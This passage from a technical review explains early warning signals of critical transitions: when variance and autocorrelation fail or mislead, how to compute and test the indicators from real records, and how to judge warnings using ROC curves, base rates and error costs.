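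Monitoring the upstream system gives warning that it is approaching a fold, but its fluctuations do not indicate how strongly it will push the downstream system. In these simulations, the upstream system always tipped, and the strength of that push varied. Ashwin and colleagues suggest that the Greenland ice sheet and the Atlantic overturning circulation could be connected in a similar way, because meltwater enters the ocean fastest while the ice sheet is collapsing.

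Conversely, outside conditions can change an upstream system smoothly, without tipping it, and so push a downstream system over its own threshold. Hastings and colleagues note that the upstream record then contains no sign of the coming downstream collapse. Someone monitoring a chain of systems therefore needs to know how they are connected, although a generic warning was supposed to make such detailed knowledge unnecessary.

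### Silent catastrophes

Even a slow approach to a fold under weak, steady noise can give no visible signal. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, demonstrate this with a model of juvenile prey J, adult prey A and predators P that eat only adults:

dJ/dt = A − J/(1 + J²) − 0.05J

dA/dt = J/(1 + J²) − AP − 0.1A

dP/dt = AP − mP.

Adult prey produce juveniles, which mature into adults, but beyond a certain density crowding reduces the number that mature. The control parameter is m, the predators' death rate. As m rises, adult and juvenile prey become more numerous, until at m ≈ 0.553 crowding cuts the supply of new adults so much that the predator population collapses.

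Boerlijst and colleagues added small random variations to the death rates and simulated 60,000 time units at each value of m, so a shortage of data can't explain the results. The predators never showed a warning signal, although they are the population that collapses. When the noise affected only juveniles, or affected all three groups independently, variation and autocorrelation rose only among the juveniles. When it affected only adults, or affected all three groups identically, no population showed a warning signal, and the autocorrelations fell.

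Recovery does slow down in this model, but almost entirely among the juveniles. Along the critical direction at the fold, a change of 1 in juveniles (J) accompanies a change of only 0.09 in predators (P) and none in adults (A), so counting adults or predators would miss the slowdown.

The equations also show why noise among the adults has so little effect. Predators increase when A is above m and decrease when it is below. A chance surplus of adults feeds extra predators, which then reduce the adults below m until the deficit offsets the surplus. The total number of births depends on the number of adults over the whole episode, so it barely changes. Disturbances to the adults therefore create almost no surplus of juveniles, which would take a very long time to disappear near the fold.

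A much more detailed model, with prey of many body sizes, also showed no early warning signals in juvenile or adult prey. Boerlijst and colleagues conclude that such signals are not universal, and they point out that fisheries often monitor only older fish. They studied too few models to establish that collapses without warning are common, and they don't claim this. They allow that using early warnings might still be a good general policy in conservation.

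### Late signals and better observables

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen examine a milder form of the problem, in which a stable component of the observed quantity partly hides the critical one. As long as the observed quantity contains some of the critical component, its variance must eventually grow without limit and its autocorrelation must approach 1, but these changes may appear too late to serve as a warning.

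Suppose an observer raises the alarm when the variance is 50 per cent above its value at μ = 0.5, and the stable component recovers at a rate of 1. Under the formula, the alarm comes at μ = 0.22 if the stable component is absent, and at μ = 0.10 if both components contribute noise of equal strength to the observation. If the noise from the stable component is ten times stronger, the alarm comes at about μ = 0.0001, by which time noise would almost certainly have tipped the system.

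Someone who treated the observed quantity as the critical one would also underestimate the danger. With equal noise, they would infer from the 50 per cent rise that 44 per cent of the original distance to the fold remained, when only 21 per cent did.

A similar delay can occur even if the observer measures every variable. Ashwin and colleagues simulate a system with two eigenvalues. The one that starts closer to zero stays almost constant while the other moves towards zero. The slowest recovery therefore shows no clear trend until the second eigenvalue becomes the closer one, late in the approach to the tipping point.

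One response is to construct a better quantity to observe. Lohmann and Gottwald (2025), in *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points*, warn that some quantities even show the opposite of the expected trend. They combine many measured variables into a function of the system's state that captures its slow recovery, rather than choosing one quantity in advance. They estimate this function with a diffusion map, an algorithm that connects similar observed states and follows a random walk between them. Slow features of that walk reveal directions in which the system settles slowly.

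Lohmann and Gottwald report that this method gives strong signals in simple models and in a global ocean model whose overturning circulation tips. It works well when many variables are available, but it needs plenty of data, and their data sets typically contain about 10,000 samples. It also cannot recover an unmeasured variable that leaves no trace in the measured ones. When researchers have a model but little data, Hastings and colleagues suggest choosing a quantity that clearly distinguishes the present state from the state on the ridge, because such quantities usually respond strongly to the critical direction.

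### Chaotic fluctuations

The theory so far describes systems that would stay in one state without noise. Many populations would still fluctuate, sometimes chaotically, meaning they follow fixed rules but tiny differences in their starting state grow rapidly. The attractor of such a system is the set of states it keeps moving through. Small disturbances grow within a chaotic attractor even when the attractor as a whole is stable, so there may be no local recovery rate that falls to zero before the system leaves the attractor.

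Evers, Borsboom and colleagues (2024), in *Early warning signals of complex critical transitions in deterministic dynamics*, describe conflicting evidence on whether warning signals precede chaotic transitions. In 2010 Hastings and Wysham tested several ecological models and found no clear, reliable change in variance or skewness before several such transitions. Carpenter and Brock found strong signals in a similar model, but they looked at the spatial pattern of the whole system, while Hastings and Wysham looked at individual patches. This difference in what they measured may partly explain the disagreement.

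Evers and colleagues then simulated four competing species without any noise. They gradually changed the strength of competition, which took the system through 16 transitions between steady states, cycles and chaos. The indicators performed well for most of these transitions, even with lower-quality data. Without random disturbances, slow recovery could not have enlarged the fluctuations. Instead, the attractor itself changed in size, shape or rhythm as competition changed.

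Warning signs can still appear before transitions in systems with complex dynamics, but we can't assume that critical slowing down causes them. A rise in variance before one chaotic transition gives no general reason to expect a rise before another, and Evers and colleagues conclude that no signature is universal.

### Noise that imitates slowing

Variance and autocorrelation can also rise in a system with no threshold. According to *Dynamical Stability Indicator based on Autoregressive Moving-Average Models*, a change in the noise can raise both, and Hastings and colleagues note that this can happen even in a purely linear system, which has no second state to tip into.

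This requires noise with a memory, which climate scientists call red noise. Let k = |λ| be the system's recovery rate and let β be the rate at which the disturbances lose their memory. In the formulas that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen derive, the autocorrelation between observations Δt apart is

ρ = (k·exp(−βΔt) − β·exp(−kΔt)) / (k − β),

and the variance is s²/(k(k + β)), where s² is the variance of the disturbances themselves.

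Suppose the recovery rate stays fixed at k = 1 while β falls from 2 to 0.5, as it might if spells of warm weather became longer. With Δt = 1, the autocorrelation rises from 0.60 to 0.85. The variance doubles, even though the disturbances are no stronger. An analyst who assumed white noise would conclude that the system was losing stability.

Swapping k and β leaves the formula for ρ unchanged. If β stays at 1 and the recovery rate k falls from 2 to 0.5, the autocorrelation again rises from 0.60 to 0.85, but the variance increases eightfold instead of doubling. This difference could distinguish the two explanations, but only if the strength of the disturbances has stayed constant.

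Red noise preserves a genuine signal and can amplify it. When k falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance increases tenfold under white noise but 55-fold under red noise with β = 0.1. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen caution that the larger increase may still be harder to detect. Strongly correlated observations contain less independent information, so a reliable estimate needs a longer record.

The main reply is to estimate the recovery rate while allowing for the memory of the noise. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen cite Morr and Boers's 2024 method for detecting transitions under red noise. *Dynamical Stability Indicator based on Autoregressive Moving-Average Models* proposes another indicator, based on models in which each observation depends on earlier observations and earlier random disturbances. This indicator peaked before rate-induced tipping in a simulation of the Atlantic circulation. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen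 favour fitting a model of the full dynamics to the data instead of reducing a record to its variance and autocorrelation.

These methods have a firmer basis than a simple test for rising autocorrelation, but they are still limited by the symmetry between k and β. In the linear model, swapping the two rates leaves the record's whole frequency spectrum unchanged, so even an unlimited record of the system alone would not show which rate belongs to the system and which to the noise. An analyst needs further information, such as a separate record of the weather or a good reason to think that the disturbances' autocorrelation decays faster than the system recovers.

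### Slowing before a harmless change

Recovery can also genuinely slow down when no jump is coming. This happens because slow recovery is a sign of sensitivity to outside conditions, and a system can be very sensitive without having a threshold. *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, a 2013 paper by Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues, reports such slowing.

In the lake model, a small rise in the nutrient load a raises the equilibrium turbidity x* by 1/|λ| times as much, where |λ| is the recovery rate. Turbidity therefore responds strongly to nutrients in a lake that recovers slowly, whether or not the lake has two stable states.

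If b and h stay at 1 and p at 8, but the strength of recycling r is reduced from 1 to 0.4, the lake has only one equilibrium at every load. As the load rises from 0.5 to 0.79, the recovery rate still falls from 0.98 to 0.19. The variance increases about fivefold, and the autocorrelation between observations one time unit apart rises from 0.38 to 0.83. The lake then becomes turbid steeply but smoothly, and the recovery rate is back up to 0.84 by a load of 1.0. Lowering the load would clear the water along the same path, with no hysteresis.

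This lake slows down more than the original one, whose recovery rate was still 0.35 shortly before the fold. A measured recovery rate of 0.2 could therefore belong to a lake close to collapse or to one that will never jump. The recovery rate distinguishes them only at the very end of the approach to the fold, where λ reaches zero.

The term "false alarm" is slightly misleading for the smooth case, since the lake's managers might well want to know that its water is about to become cloudy. But waiting is much less risky if the response is smooth, because they can act after the water has changed and still reverse it. The indicators can't distinguish a smooth response from a tipping point, so evidence for a tipping point has to come from elsewhere, such as experiments or knowledge of the lake's feedbacks.

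A system can also approach a real threshold and then retreat from it. Ashwin and colleagues simulate conditions that worsen almost to the fold and then improve. The indicators correctly detect the loss of stability, but extrapolating their trend from near the worst point predicts a collapse that never happens. In a larger set of simulations, where conditions worsen temporarily and cross the threshold only in some runs, predictions are considerably less accurate than when conditions change in one direction. Past fluctuations can indicate how stable the system is now, but whether it collapses also depends on how the control parameter changes next.

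### Expected signals by type of transition

The table assumes an ideal record, long enough and precise enough to measure any trend that exists.

| Situation | Expected signal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slow approach to a fold, with the critical direction disturbed and observed | Variance and autocorrelation rise | λ approaches zero |
| Noise-induced tipping under fixed conditions | None | λ stays constant while chance pushes the system over the ridge |
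| Noise-induced tipping as white noise grows stronger | Variance rises, autocorrelation does not | The disturbances grow, but recovery does not slow |
| Sudden shock | None | The push need not depend on the system's earlier stability |
| Rate-induced tipping after a sudden increase in speed | None before the increase | The system recovers normally until the valley starts to move too fast |
| Rate-induced tipping as the speed rises slowly | Both rise once the drift is removed | The system approaches a fold in the moving frame |
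| Downstream system that tips during an upstream collapse | None downstream until the upstream collapse begins | The downstream system's conditions change only during that collapse |
| Fold with the critical direction undisturbed or unobserved | None, or very late | Stable directions dominate the record |
| Departure from a chaotic attractor | No general pattern | Fluctuations reflect the attractor's shape as well as its stability |
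| Steep but smooth response to conditions | Both rise, then fall | Sensitivity peaks without λ reaching zero |
| Approach to a fold that reverses in time | Both rise, then fall | Stability declines and then returns |
| Linear system under noise with a lengthening memory | Both rise | The disturbances last longer, but recovery does not slow |

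## Computing the indicators from a record

Real records are short, have gaps and usually drift, so a signal that theory predicts may not be visible in them. An analyst looking for it has to make several choices about the data, and a poor choice can hide a real trend or create a false one.

### The standard procedure

Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, set out the usual procedure, which in outline has six steps:

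1. Choose a variable, keep the part of its record before the transition, and make the observations evenly spaced in time.
2. Subtract the long-term trend and the seasonal cycle, which leaves the residuals.
3. Slide a window along the residuals, usually one observation at a time.
4. Compute the variance and the lag-1 autocorrelation within each window.
5. Use Kendall's τ to measure how consistently each indicator rises.
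6. Repeat with other settings, and compare τ with its values in surrogate series, which are artificial records that resemble the original but have no approaching transition.

If the residuals u₁, …, uₙ in a window have mean zero, their variance is about the average of uₜ², and their lag-1 autocorrelation is about Σuₜuₜ₊₁ / Σuₜ².

Dakos and colleagues tried this on a simulated population whose harvest rate rose until the population collapsed through a fold, at about step 970 of 1,000. They analyzed the first 970 steps using windows of 485 steps. The autocorrelation rose almost in a straight line, with a τ of 0.94. In a second simulation, with stronger noise and a population that flickered between its two states, the standard deviation rose for most of the record and then declined.

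### Preparing the data

Some variables cannot show critical slowing down. In an efficient market, minute-to-minute returns have almost no autocorrelation by definition, so *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), a study of cryptocurrency markets, uses the logarithm of the price instead.

Removing the trend matters because a drifting average resembles slow fluctuation. Suppose the residuals are white noise with a standard deviation of 1, but a leftover trend raises them by 2.5 over a window. The variance in that window is then about 1.5 instead of 1, and the autocorrelation is 0.34 instead of 0. A seasonal cycle has a similar effect.

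The usual remedy is to subtract a smooth curve, often a weighted average of nearby observations whose weights follow a bell curve. Dakos and colleagues set the width of the bell curve, called the bandwidth, to 10 per cent of the record. A wide bandwidth can leave some of the trend behind, while a narrow one makes the smooth curve follow the data so closely that subtracting it also removes the slow fluctuations that should grow near a bifurcation. For example, subtracting a five-day average would remove most of the evidence that a system takes ten days to recover. Someone monitoring a system in real time has no future observations to average, so the cryptocurrency study subtracts a moving average of past values only.

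Gaps are a problem because computing autocorrelation requires evenly spaced data. Analysts often fill a gap by drawing a straight line between its neighbours, but this makes the record artificially smooth. In a white-noise record with every second value missing, filling the gaps this way raises the autocorrelation from 0 to 0.67. Dakos and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the density of filled points stays constant along the record. If gaps become more common towards the end, filling them can produce a rising trend in autocorrelation even if the system is not slowing down.

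A change of instrument can also change the indicators when the system itself has not changed. Measurement error is usually independent from one observation to the next, so it raises the measured variance and lowers the measured autocorrelation. If a system has a true variance of 1 and a true autocorrelation of 0.8, a better instrument that reduces the error variance from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the measured autocorrelation from 0.53 to 0.73 and lowers the measured variance from 1.5 to 1.1. An analyst who looked only at autocorrelation would mistake the effect of the new instrument for a loss of stability.

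### How many observations it takes

An autocorrelation α estimated from n observations has a standard error of about

√((1 − α²)/n).

For α = 0.8, this is 0.085 with 50 observations and 0.0085 with 5,000. George, Kachhara and Ambika (2021), in *Early warning signals for critical transitions in complex systems*, give the same formula with n − 3 in place of n, and caution that it is a lower bound.

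If the autocorrelation rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the recovery rate has fallen by more than half. For an analyst comparing two separate windows of 50 observations each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.105, slightly larger than the rise itself. With 5,000 observations in each window, the same rise would be about ten times its standard error.

Variance is also hard to estimate, because successive observations are correlated. At α = 0.8, 50 observations contain about as much information about the variance as 11 independent ones, so the estimate has a standard error of roughly 43 per cent of the true variance.

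A window has to be long enough to give a steady estimate, but Le Penru and colleagues note that the system's statistical properties should also stay roughly constant within it. Short records may not allow both. In *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic*, the researchers sampled populations every three days, so a 30-day window contained only ten observations. With that window, the indicators often fell over time, which the researchers took as a sign that the results might be unreliable.

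### How far apart to sample

Sampling more often helps only up to a point. Let k = |λ| be the recovery rate, T the duration of the window and Δt the interval between observations. Converting the error in α into an error in k gives a relative error of about

√((exp(2kΔt) − 1) / (kΔt·kT)).

As the interval between observations becomes very short, the relative standard error of the estimated recovery rate k approaches √(2/(kT)), where T is the length of the window. This limit depends only on kT, the number of return times the window covers, so a window of 50 return times gives an error of at best 20 per cent, however many observations it contains. For the same accuracy, the record must be about three times as long if observations are one return time apart, and about 67 times as long if they are three return times apart.

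If a lake recovers in one week but is sampled monthly, the autocorrelation between successive samples is about 0.01. If the return time doubles to two weeks, the autocorrelation rises only to 0.11, and its standard error after five years of sampling is still 0.13. Dakos and colleagues note that many monitoring programmes deliberately space out their observations to avoid autocorrelation, which makes their records unsuitable for this method.

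Widely spaced records can still show rising variance because variance does not depend on the sampling interval. However, Proverbio, Skupin and Gonçalves (2023) emphasise in *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions* that variance also depends on the noise.

The formula also implies that the recovery rate becomes harder to estimate as a system slows down. If k falls to a quarter of its earlier value, a window of fixed length covers a quarter as many return times, and the relative error doubles. In the simulations in *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown* (Brock and Carpenter, 2012), the uncertainty of related indicators also became large close to the transition.

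### Testing the trend

Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of values in a series in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. For the series 3, 5, 4, 6, 8, nine of the ten pairs rise and one falls, so τ is 0.8. Because τ depends only on the order of the values, an autocorrelation that rose steadily from 0.50 to 0.51 would have a τ of 1.

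A standard significance test for τ uses the fact that, if n values are independent and have no trend, τ varies around zero with variance 2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1)). Indicators from sliding windows are far from independent because the windows overlap. A record of 970 observations has 486 windows of 485 observations, and each window shares all but one of its observations with the next. The formula gives τ a standard deviation of 0.03, so a value as small as 0.06 would look significant. But only the first and last windows have no observations in common, so the 486 values contain little more information than two separate estimates would.

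Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ*, measured how window length affects τ in 400 simulated records of a population under constant harvesting, where any trend was due to chance. Longer windows produced more extreme values of τ. A value at the 90th percentile with windows of 5 per cent of the record was only at the 60th with windows of 50 per cent. They also simulated records of a system approaching a fold. With 2,000 or more observations, τ tended to be positive, but with 200 or fewer it was almost as likely to be negative as positive.

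One way to account for the indicator's autocorrelation when testing its trend is to use the modified Mann–Kendall test, which corrects the variance formula and which Chen and colleagues recommend. Another is to run the whole procedure on surrogate series. Dakos and colleagues fitted the residuals with a fixed-coefficient model in which each value depends on earlier values and earlier random disturbances. They generated 1,000 surrogate series from the model and computed τ for each. The p-value is the share of surrogates whose τ is at least as high as the observed one.

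There are several ways to make surrogates:

- Fourier phase randomisation breaks the record into waves of different frequencies, keeps the size of each wave and shuffles their timing. This preserves the record's overall autocorrelation while removing any systematic change in it.
- Block bootstrapping cuts the record into stretches and resamples them, which preserves the dependence within each stretch.
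- *Unveiling Early Warning Signals of Systemic Risks in Banks* (2023) uses real data instead, comparing τ in the year before a crash with its values over 1,000 earlier days.

The last method works only if the earlier period was calm and otherwise comparable. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) cautions that choosing a surrogate model is not straightforward and that a significant trend can arise without critical slowing down. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about p-values. A p-value of 0.001 means that a linear process with constant properties would rarely produce such a trend, not that the system has a 99.9 per cent chance of tipping. Growing noise or a new instrument could also produce a low p-value.

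Boettiger and Hastings use a more specific test in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*. They fit one model in which the system approaches a fold and another in which its conditions stay constant, then simulate both to see how well the two can be distinguished with the available data. The simulations give a direct estimate of the error rates, provided that one of the two models is roughly right.

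Whichever test is used, the result should not depend on one convenient choice of settings. *Where does the criticality live?* tries 39 combinations of smoothing, window length and record length for each variable and reports how many give a significant rise. Because these combinations reuse the same data, agreement among them does not count as 39 independent confirmations. It mainly rules out a rise that appears only with particular settings.

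### Disturbing the system on purpose

All these methods infer the recovery rate from natural fluctuations. The alternative is to apply a small disturbance, record how the deviation u shrinks, and plot its logarithm against time. While u is small the plot should be a straight line with slope λ. Repeating the test as conditions change shows whether recovery is slowing.

Pushing the system and measuring its recovery can be much quicker than estimating the recovery rate from its usual fluctuations. Suppose a push moves the system ten standard deviations of those fluctuations away from equilibrium. After one return time, it is still about 3.7 standard deviations away, and random disturbances have added an error of about 0.9, so a single test gives the recovery rate to within about 25 per cent. Estimating the rate from the usual fluctuations alone would take at least 30 return times of closely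 spaced data to be as accurate.

Deliberately pushing the system can also distinguish slow recovery from noise with a long memory, which a passive record alone cannot do. This works because the average response to repeated pushes depends only on the system's own recovery.

The size of the push is hard to choose. It has to be large compared with the noise but small compared with the distance to the unstable state, and near a fold these requirements conflict. In the earlier example with μ = 0.04, the unstable state is less than four standard deviations away, so a push of ten standard deviations towards it would tip the system. Pushing the other way is safer but makes the system look more stable than it is, because from a deviation of 0.4 on that side it initially returns twice as fast as the linear theory predicts. The push must also move the system along the critical direction. Nobody could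 run such a test on an ocean current or a national economy.

### Several variables at once

When a record has several variables, an analyst can use their covariance matrix to look for the critical direction. The matrix lists how much each variable varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Its largest eigenvalue is the variance along the direction in which the system fluctuates most.

For example, suppose two neighbouring lakes each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.2. The eigenvalues are 1.2 and 0.8, so the main direction accounts for 60 per cent of the total variance. If the variances rise to 3 and the covariance to 2.2, the eigenvalues become 5.2 and 0.8, and the main direction's share rises to 87 per cent. The lakes now fluctuate mostly together, and slowing along that shared direction would explain the change.

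In *Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix as early warning signals for critical transitions* (2019), Chen, O'Dea and colleagues propose two indicators, the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix and its share of the sum of all the eigenvalues. They show that the largest eigenvalue becomes much larger than the others near a bifurcation that a change in a single condition can cause, as long as the random disturbances are not concentrated in one place. They applied the method to simulated landscapes of 400 connected cells. The eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue shows which cells contribute most to the slow fluctuations, and so which regions are most vulnerable. A related method, degenerate fingerprinting, uses this eigenvector to weight the variables, combines them into a single series, and computes its autocorrelation.

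Estimating a large covariance matrix takes a lot of data. If 400 cells fluctuated independently, each with a variance of 1, the largest eigenvalue estimated from 400 independent snapshots would be about 4 instead of 1. This sampling error would hide a modest rise in variance along the true critical direction.

### Many places and few observations

Observations from many places can partly replace a long record. Spatial variance is the variance across places at one moment, and spatial correlation measures how closely each place resembles its neighbours. As recovery slows, a disturbance in one place has more time to affect nearby places before it fades, so neighbours tend to become more alike.

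This works best where all places are similar. In a network, some nodes (the individual places or components) have many more connections than others and so have different equilibrium states. Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, shows that the expected spatial variance is the sum of two parts:

E[V] = S + Φ.

S is the variance among the nodes' equilibrium states, and Φ is the variance from the nodes' fluctuations. Near a fold, only Φ can grow without limit, while S may rise or fall. If connections raise the states of well-connected nodes above the rest, the nodes' equilibria move closer together as those connections weaken. S can then fall by more than Φ rises, so the total variance declines as the system approaches collapse.

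Even Φ grows only if random disturbances excite the critical direction and the nodes do not all move equally along it, because a fluctuation that raises every node by the same amount leaves the differences between them unchanged. Skewness, kurtosis (a measure of how common extreme values are) and Moran's I (a measure of spatial correlation) are less reliable still, because near the bifurcation they approach values that depend on the network, with no general direction of change.

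Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026) reduce the problem in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* by subtracting each node's baseline (its average state far from the tipping point) before computing the spatial variance. They tested this on 40 networks under ten conditions, with models of species, epidemics, genes and simple two-state units. They counted a warning when the indicator steepened significantly before the tipping point. When the connections weakened, ordinary spatial variance steepened in at most 20 per cent of the networks. With the baseline subtracted, it steepened in at least 85 per cent under eight of the ten conditions and in 60 per cent under the worst.

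The method needs measurements from a time when the system was known to be far from tipping, and those measurements may not exist. Subtracting the baseline also doesn't isolate critical slowing down, because if changing conditions affect some nodes more than others, the differences from baseline will spread out even in a network with no threshold.

Observers often cannot watch every node, but Bandara and colleagues report that performance remained high when they left out up to 80 per cent of them. Some nodes are much better than others for indicators based on records over time. Masuda's theory implies that near the bifurcation, the variance of each node grows in proportion to the square of its weight in the critical direction, so the variance of a node with a weight of 0.5 grows 25 times as much as that of a node with a weight of 0.1. *Using covariance of node states to design early warning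 signals* (2025) searches for good combinations by computing τ for different sets of variances and covariances as the control parameter changes. The best of many combinations will look good partly by chance, so it needs to be tested on separate data.

### Forecasting from variance alone

A high τ does not show how far away a threshold is. To estimate the distance, the variance method that Masuda proposed in February 2026, called TIPMOC, compares a straight line with the power law

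V(u) = a(u_c − u)^(−γ) + b,

where u is the control parameter and u_c is the estimated threshold, at which the curve goes to infinity. After the first eight values of u, the method compares the two fits at each new value, using a score that penalises the curve for its two extra parameters. It raises an alarm only when the curve is clearly better three times in a row.

Masuda tested TIPMOC on simulations with up to 50 values of u and 100 samples at each. In all 100 runs of a system with a fold at u = 3.08, it raised an alarm before the threshold. The estimated threshold averaged 3.01, with a standard deviation of 0.30. Earlier alarms tended to come with lower, less accurate estimates. Accuracy also varied between systems. The error was no more than 10 per cent of the distance from the starting value of u to the threshold in 91 per cent of estimates for a harvested population, but in only 21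 per cent for a predator–prey system approaching a Hopf bifurcation.

TIPMOC avoided false alarms in two systems without a bifurcation. In one of them, variance rose in a straight line and the average τ was 0.87, higher than in any of the systems that did tip, so an analyst relying on τ would have been most confident in the wrong case. But a straight line is the alternative built into TIPMOC, and in the other system the noise stayed constant while only the control parameter changed. Neither test shows what would happen if the noise grew at an accelerating rate, which could produce the same kind of curve as an approaching bifurcation.

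The method assumes that the system settles at each value of u, that its noise stays constant, and that the measured variable includes the critical direction. An analyst who doesn't know the values of u has to assume that they are equally spaced. When Masuda made the steps uneven and the noise correlated over time, TIPMOC still detected 99 per cent of the approaching transitions, but only 32 per cent of its estimates were within the 10 per cent margin.

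The full design uses 5,000 roughly independent samples, which would take 96 years to collect at one a week. Masuda did not apply the design to real data, noting that there is still little experimental evidence that variance diverges near tipping points. Masuda suggests that for now it may be more useful for studying models.

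## Judging a warning: false alarms, base rates and trained classifiers

Using a rising indicator as a warning requires deciding how large a rise counts. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more transitions, so judging an indicator means measuring both errors, on systems that tipped and on systems that did not.

### Sensitivity, false alarms and the ROC curve

Suppose an analyst computes Kendall's τ for the autocorrelation of each of 15 lakes. Five later collapsed, with values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The other ten stayed clear, with values of 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0, −0.1, −0.2, −0.4, −0.5 and −0.7.

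If the analyst raises an alarm whenever τ exceeds 0.45, the rule catches four of the five collapses, so its sensitivity is 80 per cent. It also flags one of the ten clear lakes, so its false-alarm rate is 10 per cent. Other thresholds give a different balance:

| Alarm if τ exceeds | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 80% | 10% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 30% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. An indicator no better than chance gives a diagonal line, and a perfect one reaches the corner with full sensitivity and no false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the indicator is higher for a system that tips than for one that does not. Here, the collapsed lake has the higher τ in 45 of the 50 possible pairings of a collapsed lake with a clear one,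 so the AUC is 0.9.

*From trends to optimized forecasts* suggests choosing the threshold closest to the perfect corner of the ROC plot, which in this example is 0.45. It then measures performance by informedness, the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. Thresholds of 0.45 and 0.15 have the same informedness, although the lower one catches one more collapse and triples the false alarms. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common collapses are and how much harm each type of error does.

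The AUC contains neither piece of information. The same review cautions that AUC is sensitive to the proportions of tipping and non-tipping systems in the test. Under the ranking definition, however, copying every clear lake a hundred times would leave the AUC at 0.9 but greatly change the share of warnings that are correct.

### Why most warnings can be wrong

If 10 out of 1,000 systems will tip, an indicator with 80 per cent sensitivity and a 10 per cent false-alarm rate will flag 8 of those 10 and 99 of the other 990. Only 8 of the 107 warnings, about 7 per cent, are right.

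In general, if a share p of systems will tip, and the indicator has sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f, Bayes' theorem gives

P(tipping | warning) = sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

The share p is the base rate. A warning multiplies the odds of tipping by s/f, in this case 8, so odds of 1 to 99 become 8 to 99. Only 2 of the 893 systems without a warning will tip, so warnings could help managers decide which lakes to study more closely. But the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8 per cent for half the warnings to be right at this base rate.

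A higher base rate helps just as much. If researchers use their knowledge of the feedbacks to identify a group of lakes in which 20 per cent will collapse, about two-thirds of the original indicator's warnings will be correct. This supports the advice in the 2009 review by Scheffer and colleagues to use indicators where there is already reason to suspect a tipping point.

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) is designed around this reasoning. It first examines whether tipping is plausible in honeybee colonies, then whether a modelled collapse produces a signal, and finally whether that signal is detectable in realistic data and separates colonies that collapse from those that survive.

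For the Atlantic circulation or any other unique system, nobody can count how many similar systems tipped. *From trends to optimized forecasts* describes estimating the base rate from model simulations, records of past climates or expert judgement. The probability of tipping after a warning depends heavily on that estimate. With the same indicator, a prior probability of 1 per cent rises to 7 per cent after a warning, and a prior of 10 per cent rises to 47 per cent.

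### The cost of each error

A warning that is probably wrong can still be worth acting on. Suppose protecting a system costs 1 unit and always works, while a collapse costs L units. For the 1,000 systems above, doing nothing costs 10L. Acting on every warning costs 107 + 2L, because there are 107 warnings and two collapses come without a warning. Protecting every system costs 1,000.

Acting on warnings is the cheapest of these policies when L, the cost of a collapse, lies between about 13 and 446. Below 13, accepting the losses is cheaper, and above 446, protecting everything without waiting for a warning is cheaper. *From trends to optimized forecasts* describes the extreme case in which an action has benefits and no costs, so people should take it and an early warning system adds nothing.

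The calculation is harder in practice because protection can fail and repeated false alarms can damage the warning system's credibility. The consequences also differ between people. Residents who drink from a lake and a farmer who would have to use less fertiliser could reasonably want different thresholds, so the review proposes a "dashboard" of warnings adjusted to different users. Successful action makes warnings harder to evaluate, because a lake that stays clear after its managers respond looks the same in the record as a false alarm.

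### Earlier warnings and more false alarms

Nobody can test a prediction that a system will tip at an unspecified time. *From trends to optimized forecasts* therefore recommends forecasts over a fixed period, such as the next 20 years. The base rate has to cover the same period, since a system with a 1 per cent chance of tipping each decade has about a 5 per cent chance over five decades.

The lead time must also be long enough for people to decide what to do and for the action to take effect. If a town needs two years to approve a sewage works and four to build it, a warning three years ahead comes too late to stop the pollution. It might still give the town time to find another source of water.

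Lowering the alarm threshold gives more time but produces more false alarms. The table shows this trade-off for a system that approaches a fold as μ falls from 0.5 by 0.01 a year, under white noise of constant strength. For each threshold, it gives the time left when the system's true variance reaches that level and the false-alarm rate in a stable system. The false-alarm rate assumes that the analyst knows the stable system's normal variance and estimates its current variance from 50 observations with an autocorrelation of 0.8.

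| Alarm when variance exceeds normal by | Years left before the fold | False-alarm rate per window |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32 | about 25% |
| 50% | 22 | about 12% |
| 100% | 12.5 | about 2% |

Checking the same stable system repeatedly would produce more false alarms, and noise could tip a system approaching the fold before it got there. Longer windows would reduce false alarms but delay the signal, because they would include older data.

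Proverbio and colleagues try to improve the trade-off by combining several indicators. They tune the combination to warn as early as possible, using a model of a genetic switch under several realistic kinds of noise.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

In 1968 the California Supreme Court reversed a conviction that rested on a misuse of probability. An expert witness had calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching a description of the offender. The lower courts took this to mean that a person who did match was almost certainly guilty. But in a large enough population, several innocent people might match. Mistaking the chance that a random person matches for the chance that a matching person is innocent is known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

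Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, argue that research on tipping points risks a version of this fallacy. Tests on historical collapses can measure how often an indicator rises before a collapse (its sensitivity), but not how often a rise leads to a collapse. They also show that choosing records because they end in a collapse can create apparent signals in systems that were never approaching a bifurcation.

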